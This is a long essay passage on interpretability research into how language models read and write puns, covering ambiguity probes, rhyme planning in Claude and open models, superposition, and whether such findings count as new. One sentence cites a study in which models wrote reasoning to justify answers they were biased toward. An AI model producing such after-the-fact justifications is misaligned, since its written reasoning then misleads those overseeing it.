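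Hanna and Mueller looked for such a process in Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, by asking it questions after complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answers are that the boy smiled and that he did not feed the chicken. The model answered 83% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those it had used to read the fragments (0% and 0.2%). Changing the earlier grammatical features hardly affected the answers, and many of the features that did affect them simply favored "Yes" or "No".

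A model could likewise have both meanings of "battery" active while reading and then base its explanation on something else. But the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first set of features reproduced only 7% and 23% of Gemma's preferences, and features outside that set may have carried the interpretation forward. Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognizing it, and mention humor as a use of ambiguity that requires recognition. A model may have both meanings active without representing that there are two.

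### What remains of an abandoned reading

In a transformer, a new reading can replace an old one at later words while the old one survives at earlier words. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, showed this by following a garden-path sentence with the start of another sentence. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", models were more likely to read "the baby" as the object of "washed" in "While the nurse washed the baby". The experiment controlled for the missing comma and the choice of verb. Averaged over 22 models, the log-odds of the object reading rose by 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds. This rise in log-odds was about three quarters of that produced by a sentence in which the man does hunt the deer.

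Ding then replaced the vectors at "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted", where the deer was never the object. This left 37% of the effect on average across nine models, but almost none in the two largest. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" left the whole effect. The abandoned reading stays at the noun, where the model first computed it, and the model can still use it when processing later words. The vectors after the correction instead make a similar garden path less surprising later on, especially if the first correction was very unexpected.

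In the German soup joke, the vectors before "son" would still represent a girl after the later ones had switched to representing a boy. A defender of the error-catching theories could call this replacement, because the newest vectors contain only the corrected belief, while a script theorist could say the model holds two scripts together. To decide between these readings, a researcher has to find out which vectors the model uses when it judges the joke.

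The answer may depend on which judgment is tested. Models often wrongly answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", as people do. But the sentences that most often led to this mistake were not the ones that most influenced later text.

### Getting from "shellfish" to "selfish"

Both meanings of "battery" start out in one vector, but there is no obvious reason for the vector for "shellfish" to contain the meaning of "selfish". A model has to get from "shellfish" to "selfish" through the setup, the spelling or the sound. It reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so anything it knows about their sound has to come from text.

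Models learn a good deal about pronunciation this way. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a probe to list the sounds in a word from its initial vector in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when it had only random vectors. It also gave a direction for each sound. The researchers subtracted the direction for the vowel in "leet" from that word's vector and added the direction for the vowel in "bet". As they strengthened the change, the model's suggested rhymes tended to switch to words with the new vowel.

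They also found an attention head that carries information about a word's sound to the place where the model writes a rhyme for it. Patching this head alone shifted the model about halfway from one rhyme to another. No other component shifted it more than a fifth of the way.

Language models' knowledge of how words sound has gaps. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to tell rhyming pairs from other pairs, using only rhymes whose last three letters differ. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, probes on the best layers were about 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting slashes between the letters, so that the models processed each one separately, raised the best scores in two Llama models to about 85%. Ordinary tokens can hide the letters that indicate a sound, and their boundaries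 often don't match those of syllables.

Gaps like these may explain some failures on sound-alike puns. In Loakman's study, models were less likely to explain such puns well than same-spelling ones, and Zangari and Marcuzzo found many explanations that paired words that don't sound alike. But *I See What You Did There* (2026), which tested puns that combine a picture with text, found that two models explained sound-alike puns better than same-spelling ones. GPT-5.1's F1 scores were 0.80 and 0.76, and GPT-4o's were 0.74 and 0.68. GPT-4o's higher score on sound-alike puns came entirely from fewer false alarms, since it explained slightly fewer of the real ones (84%, against 87% for same-spelling puns). The pictures may also have helped by showing one of the meanings.

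The crab joke is a poor test of whether a model uses sound, because "shellfish" and "selfish" also look alike. The small Llama models that called the crab "greedy" may have missed the connection, or they may not have processed the sentence as a joke. The magician's "hare" would be a better test, and McLaughlin's method could be applied to it. If a model connects "hare" to "hair" by sound, changing the vowel in the vector for "hare" should make "hair" harder to find in the later activations. If the model relies on the familiar phrase "pulled his hair out", the change should make little difference.

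### Two meanings or two overlapping features

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Neural Mechanics describes a pun as "a form of superposition in visible human vocabulary", because one word carries two concepts.

The comparison suits the word "battery" on its own better than the pun. The word's initial vector does seem to combine two senses. But packing features together works best when they are rarely active at the same time, because active features interfere with each other, and a pun needs both meanings active at once. "Battery" would also remain ambiguous in a network with unlimited dimensions, which could give each sense a separate direction.

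*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that word identity confounds measures of superposition. Two uses of "battery" start with the same vector, so their representations overlap for a reason unrelated to a shortage of dimensions. In GPT-2, the paper's measure of this overlap falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last as the senses separate.

Overlapping directions can also make a second meaning appear where there is none. Let a and b be directions of length 1 for the crime and the power cell, with an invented cosine of 0.3 between them. Suppose that the activation h in a police report is exactly a. Its dot product with b is 0.3, although the electrical meaning is absent. If h = αa + βb and the cosine is c, the true strength of the electrical meaning is

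β = (h·b − c(h·a)) / (1 − c²).

For the police report, this gives (0.3 − 0.3) / 0.91 = 0. For a pun with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the dot products are 1.15 and 0.8, and the formula recovers β = 0.5. Real activations contain many other features that may overlap with b, so the researcher also needs readings from closely matched ordinary sentences.

### Four sentences that end in "battery"

For the iPhone joke, a researcher could use four sentences, each after the same lead-in, such as "My neighbor said that":

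1. The pun: "the dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with battery".
2. The criminal meaning: "the dangerous plumber was arrested and charged with battery".
3. The electrical meaning: "the dangerous iPhone was repaired and shipped with battery".
4. An unrelated surprise: "the dangerous teapot was arrested and charged with battery".

The close match matters because small differences can dominate a readout. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracts one sentence's vector from another's and translates the difference into words. In the model Phi-2, the vector at the end of "The hot dog was" mostly yields words such as "not" and "more". Subtracting the vector for "The cold dog was" leaves words such as "crispy" and "delicious". But when one sentence ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference between those words hid the difference in topic until the last few layers. Tuomi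 chose the examples from several hundred, and networks that differed only in their random starting points produced almost entirely different words. The words are therefore only a rough guide to what a particular model distinguishes.

Subtracting the plumber sentence from the pun would also bring out words about phones in general. Two extra sentences that end in "theft" would remove most of these:

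D = [h(iPhone, battery) − h(plumber, battery)] − [h(iPhone, theft) − h(plumber, theft)].

Each h is the vector at the last word, and D is what "iPhone" adds to "battery" in particular.

The researcher should use a separate probe for each meaning to follow both through the layers, as in the test of script theory. A single probe that chooses between the meanings could give 0.5 either when both are present or when neither is. The Jacobian lens can check the results in the middle layers, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens's readouts turn into the predicted next word in the last few layers. The electrical meaning should be stronger in the pun than in the plumber and teapot sentences, though it may still be present in those sentences because both contain "charged" and "battery".

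The researcher would then delete one meaning at a time, at "battery" and every later position, and check whether the model still groups the sentence with other puns and can still explain it. The deletion has to cover many layers, because the model could otherwise rebuild the meaning from "iPhone" and the initial vector for "battery". If the model still understands the sentence about the repaired phone after the researcher deletes the electrical meaning, the deletion has failed.

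| View | Meanings from "battery" onward | Criminal meaning deleted | Electrical meaning deleted | Teapot sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script theory | Both, in any proportion | Pun lost | Pun lost | Not a pun |
| Probabilistic | Both, nearly balanced | Pun fades as the balance shifts | Pun fades as the balance shifts | Not a pun |
| Error-catching | Electrical replaces criminal | Pun survives if deletion follows the switch | Pun lost | Not a pun |
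| Surface matching | One, both or neither | Pun survives | Pun survives | Pun |

Both meanings might remain readable even if deleting either one has no effect. If the model still rejected the teapot sentence, it would be distinguishing puns from other surprises in a way that the two probes had missed.

The soup joke is a fairer test of the error-catching theories, because "battery" never makes the criminal meaning false. If those theories are right, the belief that the child is a girl should be weak from "son" onward. Deleting what remains of that belief from that point should not spoil the joke, but deleting the new belief that the child is a boy should.

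## Does a model choose the punchline before writing towards it?

The experiments so far concern jokes that a model reads. Writing a joke is different because the setup has to suit a word that hasn't appeared yet. For example, "battery" is a pun only if "iPhone" is already in the sentence. The obvious solution is to pick the punchline first, as JAPE did when it chose "cereal killer" before composing the question.

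A language model writes from left to right and can't go back to fix a setup. It could still pick "battery" before the first word and write towards it. Or it could start with a dangerous iPhone, have the police arrest it, choose "charged" because that word suits both phones and suspects, and only then arrive at "battery". Either process could produce the same sentence, so the finished joke doesn't show which one the model used. The Neural Mechanics tests don't show this either, because they supplied the setups and the models only had to find the last word.

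Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may keep it from naming the city. But the model would write "is" either way, so this is only forward planning. A planned joke also needs backward planning, because the representation of the punchline has to lead the model to put the iPhone into the setup.

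### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

The best-known evidence that a model writes towards a word comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the March 2025 paper from Anthropic that also examined Claude's addition, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it finish the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected improvisation, with cues for sound and meaning combining at the last word. Their attribution graphs suggested a different sequence:

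1. At "it", features for the sound of "grab it" became active.
2. At the line break, before the second line began, those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Partway through the line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like".
4. At the end, they promoted the word "rabbit" itself.

The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer compares the hunger to an animal. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

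They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The line builds up to the animal, though it no longer rhymes. Some other successes were weaker. In a poem about a bot, adding "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green". Nothing earlier in that line prepares for "green", and a joke that prepared so little for its punchline would fail.

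Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their feature dictionary didn't include the planned words. Across all the behaviors in the paper, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Deleting the lens's directions

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported a similar result with the Jacobian lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light," the ending became "morning light." The planned word therefore affected the word before it, but a planned punchline would have to affect much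 earlier words to shape a joke's setup.

In the same paper's deletion test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words among the intact model's ten most likely next words, so that the deletion wouldn't just block what the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5's sonnets then scored well below those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sentiment classification barely changed, but accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to near zero when the deletion covered the widest band of layers.

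Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as losing its "higher-order cognitive functions" under this treatment. The evidence about planning in poetry is less specific, because a poor sonnet may have lost its planned rhymes, its subject or its meter. Writing a sonnet also takes many more words than labeling a sentence, so small errors have more chances to build up.

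Deleting the lens directions harmed stories less than sonnets, but the researchers used a narrower band for stories, from 38% to 54% of the way through the layers, because wider deletions tended to make the writing incoherent. Because of this difference, the results can't show that sonnets depend on the lens directions more than stories do. An AI grader scored the stories only modestly lower for quality, although they contained less language about what characters experienced. When Claude described its own stream of consciousness, deleting the lens directions sharply reduced its experiential language, while a control that disturbed the activations by the same amount in other directions left it near the usual level.

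### Smaller models and shorter plans

Results from open models are less consistent. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, fits the lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and scores how highly the lens ranks the word the model should be preparing. A score of 1 would mean the word always came first. On poetry prompts the lens scored 0.039, hardly better than the 0.031 of the logit lens, an older method that reads activations without the Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian lens scored 0.530 on two-step factual questions, so it works on this model but finds almost no planned rhymes, perhaps because the model is too small to plan them. The tutorial used the lens only to read activations and didn't swap any directions.

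In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise in this way. Gemma-2-2B did plan in some programming tasks. In code for sorting a list, it wrote a comma that made room for a "1" several symbols later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for that "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

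Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models in the Qwen-3 family plan more, but only a short way ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Of the five sizes they analyzed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably, and deleting its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. They also changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

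Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" by removing the couplet's first line and the second line's last word, then letting the model fill in the missing word. If the model supplies a word that rhymes with "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must lead towards the rhyme. This happened in every model. When the researchers intervened at the end of the first line to steer a model towards another rhyme, the words it wrote led towards the new rhyme about as well.

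Differences between the tests partly explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which could still lead a model to the new rhyme even if the words before it didn't help. Maar and colleagues removed that guidance, which makes slight preparation easier to detect. But their result doesn't show that a model picks the rhyming word in advance. The model could attend to the end of the first line each time it writes a word, and the required sound could influence its choice.

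In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models store the rhyme. They patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
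| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But of the 14 models tested with patching, only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. The others relied on the earlier rhyming word itself. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large to be sampling error. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the Llama model is more than twice as big. All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may plan more.

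### What a punchline adds to a rhyme

No published study appears to have traced a language model writing a joke. De Ponte took a model's ability to write tailored versions of jokes as a strong sign that it had learned some mechanisms of humor, but that evidence comes only from the model's output.

The rhyme studies apply only partly to jokes. The first line of a couplet determines the sound the second must end with, but a request for a joke about phones gives no such clue to the punchline. The model might choose phones and crime as its two topics and find "battery" only while writing. It would then have planned the scripts but not the final word, and a lens used to look only for that word would miss the plan.

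Rhyme may also be unusually easy to find inside a model. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) attributes the dedicated features for rhyming sounds to the large amount of poetry and nursery rhyme in training text. An exhaustive search found no comparable groups of features for types of code or cooking. Models may still plan in those areas, but this method couldn't detect it, and it could also miss planning in jokes.

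A punchline also has to fit two meanings. Finding "battery" in the activations before the joke begins would show that the model had the word ready, but not whether it had chosen the word for its double meaning or only because batteries are associated with phones. To find out, the researcher would need separate probes for the two meanings, the crime and the power cell, as in the tests on finished puns.

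Surprise also makes planning hard to detect in jokes. The usual test for backward planning is whether the earlier words make the planned word more likely, but a good setup often makes it less likely. For example, "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent" led every model in the Neural Mechanics test to "lawyer". By Maar and colleagues' test, this setup would seem unplanned, although whoever wrote it must have had "suit" in mind. A better test for jokes would measure whether the setup supports both meanings of the last word, as Kao's distinctiveness does.

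### Plans written out in text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it is part of a model's output and implicit if it exists only in the activations. The joke system by Šuppa and colleagues plans explicitly by design, writing down how the punchline should work before it writes any jokes. A model that reasons before answering could do something similar without being told to. It might list ten puns about phones, try a setup for each and discard the bad ones.

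Once "battery" is in the written reasoning, the model needs no hidden plan, because it can attend to the word while writing the setup, as it would to a word in the user's request. An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is consistent with this: deleting the lens directions harmed Claude's answers to math problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. For jokes, a researcher could test this by changing "battery" in the reasoning to another word and checking whether the joke changes to match.

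But the written plan may come after the real choice. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. A model could likewise have "battery" active before it begins its list of puns, and include the other nine only because lists of ideas usually have several entries. Even if the list is genuine, it doesn't show how the model came up with "battery" or why it preferred that pun, since those steps still take place in the activations.

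### Replacing the punchline before the joke begins

To test whether a model chooses the punchline first, a researcher could turn off written reasoning, collect several hundred one-sentence puns about a crime, and look for each joke's final word in the model's activations just before the joke begins. If the model plans to end on "battery", for example, that word should be more strongly represented before jokes that end with it than before other jokes about crime. The comparison is needed because any request about crime might activate the word.

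Next, the researcher would swap the direction for "battery" with the direction for another word with two suitable meanings, such as "sentence", and let the model write. The swap should cover only the positions before the joke, so it can't force the last word directly. If the model had planned the iPhone joke, it should now write a different setup, perhaps "The grammar teacher went to prison for a long sentence." If it keeps the iPhone but ends with "sentence", the direction controls the ending without shaping the setup, much as "green" did in the poem about the bot. If nothing changes, either the model improvises or the researcher has found the wrong direction. The researcher could tell these apart by repeating the swap on couplets, where a working method should change the rhyme.

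A grammar teacher might also appear because the word "sentence" is associated with grammar even outside jokes. The researcher should therefore make the same swap after a request for a serious line about a crime. If the model plans puns, it should write about a judge's sentence in that case and leave grammar out. The experiment would show that the model had chosen the word for its two meanings, and written a setup to fit both, only if grammar turned up mainly in the jokes.

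## Would a mechanism for humor be new, or something symbolic AI already had?

Suppose an experiment showed that Claude picks "battery" for its two meanings and then writes the setup to fit. Yudkowsky could answer that JAPE worked this way in the 1990s, when it found "cereal killer" first and then wrote the question. The result would explain a good deal about how Claude writes puns, but it would still fail the test in his prediction market, which requires a kind of pattern that was unknown in AI and cognitive science in 2006.

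### What researchers have decoded so far

Much of what researchers have found inside language models fits Yudkowsky's expectation. The Eiffel Tower experiment located a stored fact, and attribution graphs have since traced short chains of facts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states become active, then one for Texas, which promotes the answer "Austin". Finding this inside a network that nobody programmed was an achievement, but the computation amounts to two lookups in a row, which a symbolic program could do with the entries in(Dallas, Texas) and capital(Texas, Austin). The garden-path studies likewise found subjects, objects and clause boundaries, which linguists had named long before.

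The abilities that set these models apart remain unexplained. The market's text on Mantic gives the example of "being able to talk like a person" in a January 2025 update, which is an AI summary of a comment by Yudkowsky. The Eiffel Tower result is the only actual discovery judged in the text, so readers have to infer from its list of exclusions how Yudkowsky would judge a new one.

One of Yudkowsky's own illustrations is a demonstration in which Transluce stopped Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from ranking 9.11 above 9.9 by suppressing its units for dates and Bible verses. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the researchers could identify those units because they had recorded which texts most strongly activated each unit and had trained a second AI to summarize those texts in English. Yudkowsky applauded because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly, but he recognized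 that knowing a rough association for each of millions of units is much less than knowing the full meaning of one. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a five-line Python program fits the repair better than the fault. A network that learned every use of "9.11" from the same text can confuse decimals with Bible verses, which a short program that compares decimals would never do. This finding would fail his test too, because psychologists knew about interference between learned associations long before 2006. But the fault is more like human error than like symbolic AI.

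Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an explanation has to be at the right level. An explanation of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, should describe the gears rather than the quantum fields. Likewise, a list of all of Claude's activations during the iPhone joke would be complete but too low-level to explain anything.

The findings may also look old-fashioned because of the methods used to get them. A researcher who trains a probe has to start with an already defined concept, and people name features with words they already have. Researchers would therefore find mostly familiar things even if a model were full of unfamiliar ones. That makes Yudkowsky's forecast about what researchers will find more likely to come true, but it weakens the findings as evidence about what models contain.

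### Theories older than the cutoff

The criterion creates an odd problem for humor, because the better an existing theory predicts a mechanism, the more certainly that mechanism fails. Suls published his model in 1972, Minsky published his in 1980 and Raskin in 1985, and the General Theory of Verbal Humor followed in 1991. If a researcher found that a model represents two scripts and their opposition just as Raskin described, the mechanism would not count as new, because cognitive science has known the pattern for decades.

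The later theories are harder to classify. Kao and colleagues introduced distinctiveness as a measure of puns in 2013, so a model that computed it would use a quantity that nobody had applied to jokes by 2006. But the ideas behind the measure are older. Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948, Kullback and Leibler published their divergence in 1951, and inferring a hidden topic from words was routine by 2006. Benign violation theory builds on a 1998 proposal by the linguist Thomas Veatch, and the error-catching theory of Hurley, Dennett and Adams shares its central idea with Minsky's work.

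A mechanism for humor could still be new, because the old theories are incomplete. Raskin gave no usable rule for script opposition, Suls allowed almost any proposition to resolve a joke, and even Kao's later measures left most of the variation in funniness unexplained.

But an existing idea may explain what a theory of humor leaves out. Some of the unexplained variation in ratings is presumably a matter of taste. As for finding the second meaning, the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed in 1975 that activity spreads from each concept to its associates and adds up where the paths meet. Activity would spread from both "iPhone" and "charged" to the power cell, making that sense available at "battery". If models do this, Collins and Loftus's proposal already explains how they find the second meaning.

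A researcher could test for something beyond spreading activation by building pairs of sentences in which the setup words are equally associated with each meaning, but only one sentence is a pun. Spreading activation alone couldn't tell them apart. If a model can, and a representation that separates them also drives its answers, then whatever produces that representation is at least a candidate for a new process. The pun about actors who "were on a role" suggests that such pairs exist, because it depends on an idiom that Kao's word-by-word associations missed.

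The novelty may also lie in how a model carries out familiar steps. For example, Claude adds numbers by separately estimating the sum and looking up its last digit, then combining the results. Both steps are old ideas, but no schoolbook teaches children to add this way. Under the market's title, though, a pattern counts only if its semantics, meaning what it stands for, would have been unfamiliar. The patterns in Claude's addition stand for a rough size and a last digit, which are both familiar, so the method would not count.

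The text also says its intent is that nobody will have "any inkling" of the cognition that lets language models do much more than the AI of 2006. If a new arrangement of old parts explained the difference between JAPE's riddles and Claude's, discovering it would count as such an inkling, even though each part represented something familiar.

The stated intent is a better guide than a strict reading of the title, which would imply that the AI of 2006 already had transformers, a conclusion few people would accept. The transformer was introduced in 2017, but it consists largely of weighted averages, dot products and small networks of a type that researchers used in the 1980s.

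One could check for novelty by trying to rebuild the mechanism. A programmer would use a very large store of knowledge and the methods available in 2006 to try to build a program that writes puns as good as the model's. If that worked, JAPE had lacked only knowledge, as script theorists could claim. If it worked only after the programmer added the arrangement found in the model, that arrangement was new. Almost any idea looks obvious once explained, so to limit hindsight bias, the researchers could ask experts to write down every mechanism they consider possible before they see the result.

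### Three candidates and their ancestors

Three general findings about neural networks are better candidates for novelty than anything researchers have found about jokes, though each has an older relative.

| Candidate | What it means | Relative from before 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Packing many features into few dimensions | Concepts share neurons and have overlapping directions | Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to model the visual cortex |
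| A shared internal workspace | Many parts of the model read from and write to one small set of representations | Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of 1988, and the "blackboard" programs of the 1970s |
| Numbers or positions on curves | A quantity corresponds to a point along a bent line in activation space | Place cells, found in rats in 1971, and grid cells, reported in 2005 |

Sparse coding describes each input with a few active units from a large set. Packing depends on the same sparsity, and it is a way of storing concepts rather than a new kind of concept, so it fits poorly with a question about semantics.

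Packing may not even be common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard evidence for it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature compactly, but Cammarata now points out that no later part of the network reads it back out.

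Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts during training to detect patterns related to ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 1987, the linguist George Lakoff described human categories that grow by linked steps from a central case, so this pattern may not be new.

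The workspace has the closest match in cognitive science, partly because the researchers took their definition from that field. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists properties of conscious access in people, such as being able to report a thought or hold it in mind on request, and tests for similar properties in Claude. The paper also notes that the analogy fails in places. A transformer has no obviously separate processors for its inputs, and it broadcasts information during a single pass through its layers, whereas global workspace theory describes recurrent loops in the brain. The researchers also don't know whether information enters Claude's workspace with the sudden "ignition" that marks entry in the brain.

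These differences concern how the computation is carried out, so the workspace could count as new only if someone showed that broadcasting in a single pass makes possible something the older designs couldn't do.

The curves have the weakest claim to being new. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text as a position on a curve, which helps it decide when to start a new line. Place cells and grid cells in the brain also encode position in the joint activity of many neurons. Yudkowsky had said in advance that spatial coordinates and pre-2006 neuroscience would not count as new.

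Even if one of these candidates passed, it would explain little about jokes, because a model would use a workspace or an efficient storage scheme for recipes as well as puns. A new account of humor has to identify what the model puts into the workspace when it reads a joke and what it does with that content there.

### Three replies to Yudkowsky

Some people think we understand a program only if someone could write it by hand, which nobody could do for a large language model. Critics rightly reply that this standard is too high, since a neurologist can locate the damage behind a speech disorder without being able to build a brain. Their objection doesn't apply to the market, which requires only one useful pattern of an unfamiliar kind. People could understand such a pattern without being able to reproduce the rest of the model.

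A second reply starts from the fact that some networks can be rewritten exactly as rules. Take a network whose units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula. A network with n such units therefore equals a list of at most

2ⁿ rules of the form "if these units are on, use this formula".

For 100 units the limit is about 10³⁰ rules, though many combinations never occur. Today's language models use smoother units and attention, so this exact translation doesn't apply to them. But any computer program could in principle be written as rules of some kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) survey the field and connect it with attempts to turn what networks represent into logical rules that a computer can execute.

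Whether a mechanism for humor is new has to depend on what people knew, rather than on what their notation could express. If anything expressible as rules counted as old, no discovery about a computer program could ever be new. A rule for puns that a researcher extracted from Claude could fit on one page of symbolic code and still be a discovery, provided that nobody had thought of it. People might not have been able to find that rule without first training a network.

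Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, challenge the idea that there is a single missing ingredient. They argue that one model uses many kinds of mechanism side by side. At the bottom are memorized fragments and shallow cues. Above these they distinguish three kinds of understanding:

1. Conceptual understanding joins many descriptions of one thing in a single feature. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers turned it up to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.
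2. Understanding of the state of the world connects such features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
3. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that captures the rule behind them.

A model could process the iPhone joke at all of these levels. It might recognize a stock phrase about criminal charges, have features for phones and for crime, and store the fact that phones contain batteries. Only the third kind of understanding would require a general procedure for puns. Beckmann and Queloz cite "grokking" as evidence that training can produce such procedures. In grokking, a network first memorizes its examples and much later abruptly starts to generalize, usually becoming simpler inside as it does. No published study appears to have found a circuit that implements a general procedure for jokes.

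If Beckmann and Queloz are right, an explanation of joking may be a long list of ordinary mechanisms and the ways they interact. Yudkowsky could reply that Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* already described intelligence as the work of many simple processes. But Minsky did not say which processes are involved in understanding jokes or what each one does, so a detailed answer would count as new under the market's stated intent.

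### Whether joking comes apart into pieces

All the experiments that delete one meaning of "battery" and keep the other assume that a model's ability consists of separable parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested that assumption on simpler abilities by looking for circuits, small sets of parts that cause a behavior, in five models with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions.

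They asked whether a task uses the same parts from one example to the next, which they call consistency, and whether those parts matter more to that task than to others, which they call specificity. For a task A, let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy lost on A when the researchers remove the circuit for task B. The specificity of A's circuit is then

Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B.

| Size of the parts | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs in the task | Does removal harm its own task most? |
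|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 89% or 78% | Barely, by 0.7 or 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 4% or 5% | Yes, by far |

The paired figures come from two methods of finding circuits, and a part counts as recurring if it appears in at least half of the task's examples. Large parts were consistent mainly because nearly every task used them. Single neurons were specific to particular tasks, but different examples of a task mostly used different ones. The choice of method also mattered a great deal. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of large parts with an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56.

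If addition lacks a stable circuit of neurons, jokes about phones, crabs and tailors probably lack one too. But Li and Subramani counted shared neurons, and different neurons can play the same roles. The iPhone joke and the crab joke could involve different neurons in the same arrangement, in which one set of words supports one meaning and another set supports the other. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against "humor neurons" than against a general mechanism. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, goes further and argues that researchers don't yet have a clear idea of what a circuit is.

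A more philosophical doubt concerns holism, which Grindrod explains as the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words in the language. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar uses close together. Two models can place words in different positions and still represent the same meanings, as long as each word has the same neighbors. Sparse features suggest the opposite, that the meaning of "king" is a combination of parts such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod concludes that holism survives this challenge, provided that the features are countable.

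On the holistic picture, the criminal sense of "battery" consists of ties to "assault", "arrest" and thousands of other words, so deleting it should disturb those words too. An experiment can measure this, and a deletion that left the other words undisturbed would favor the picture of separate parts. But even a holistic mechanism wouldn't be a new idea, since the linguist J. R. Firth was already tying a word's meaning to the words it appears with in 1957.

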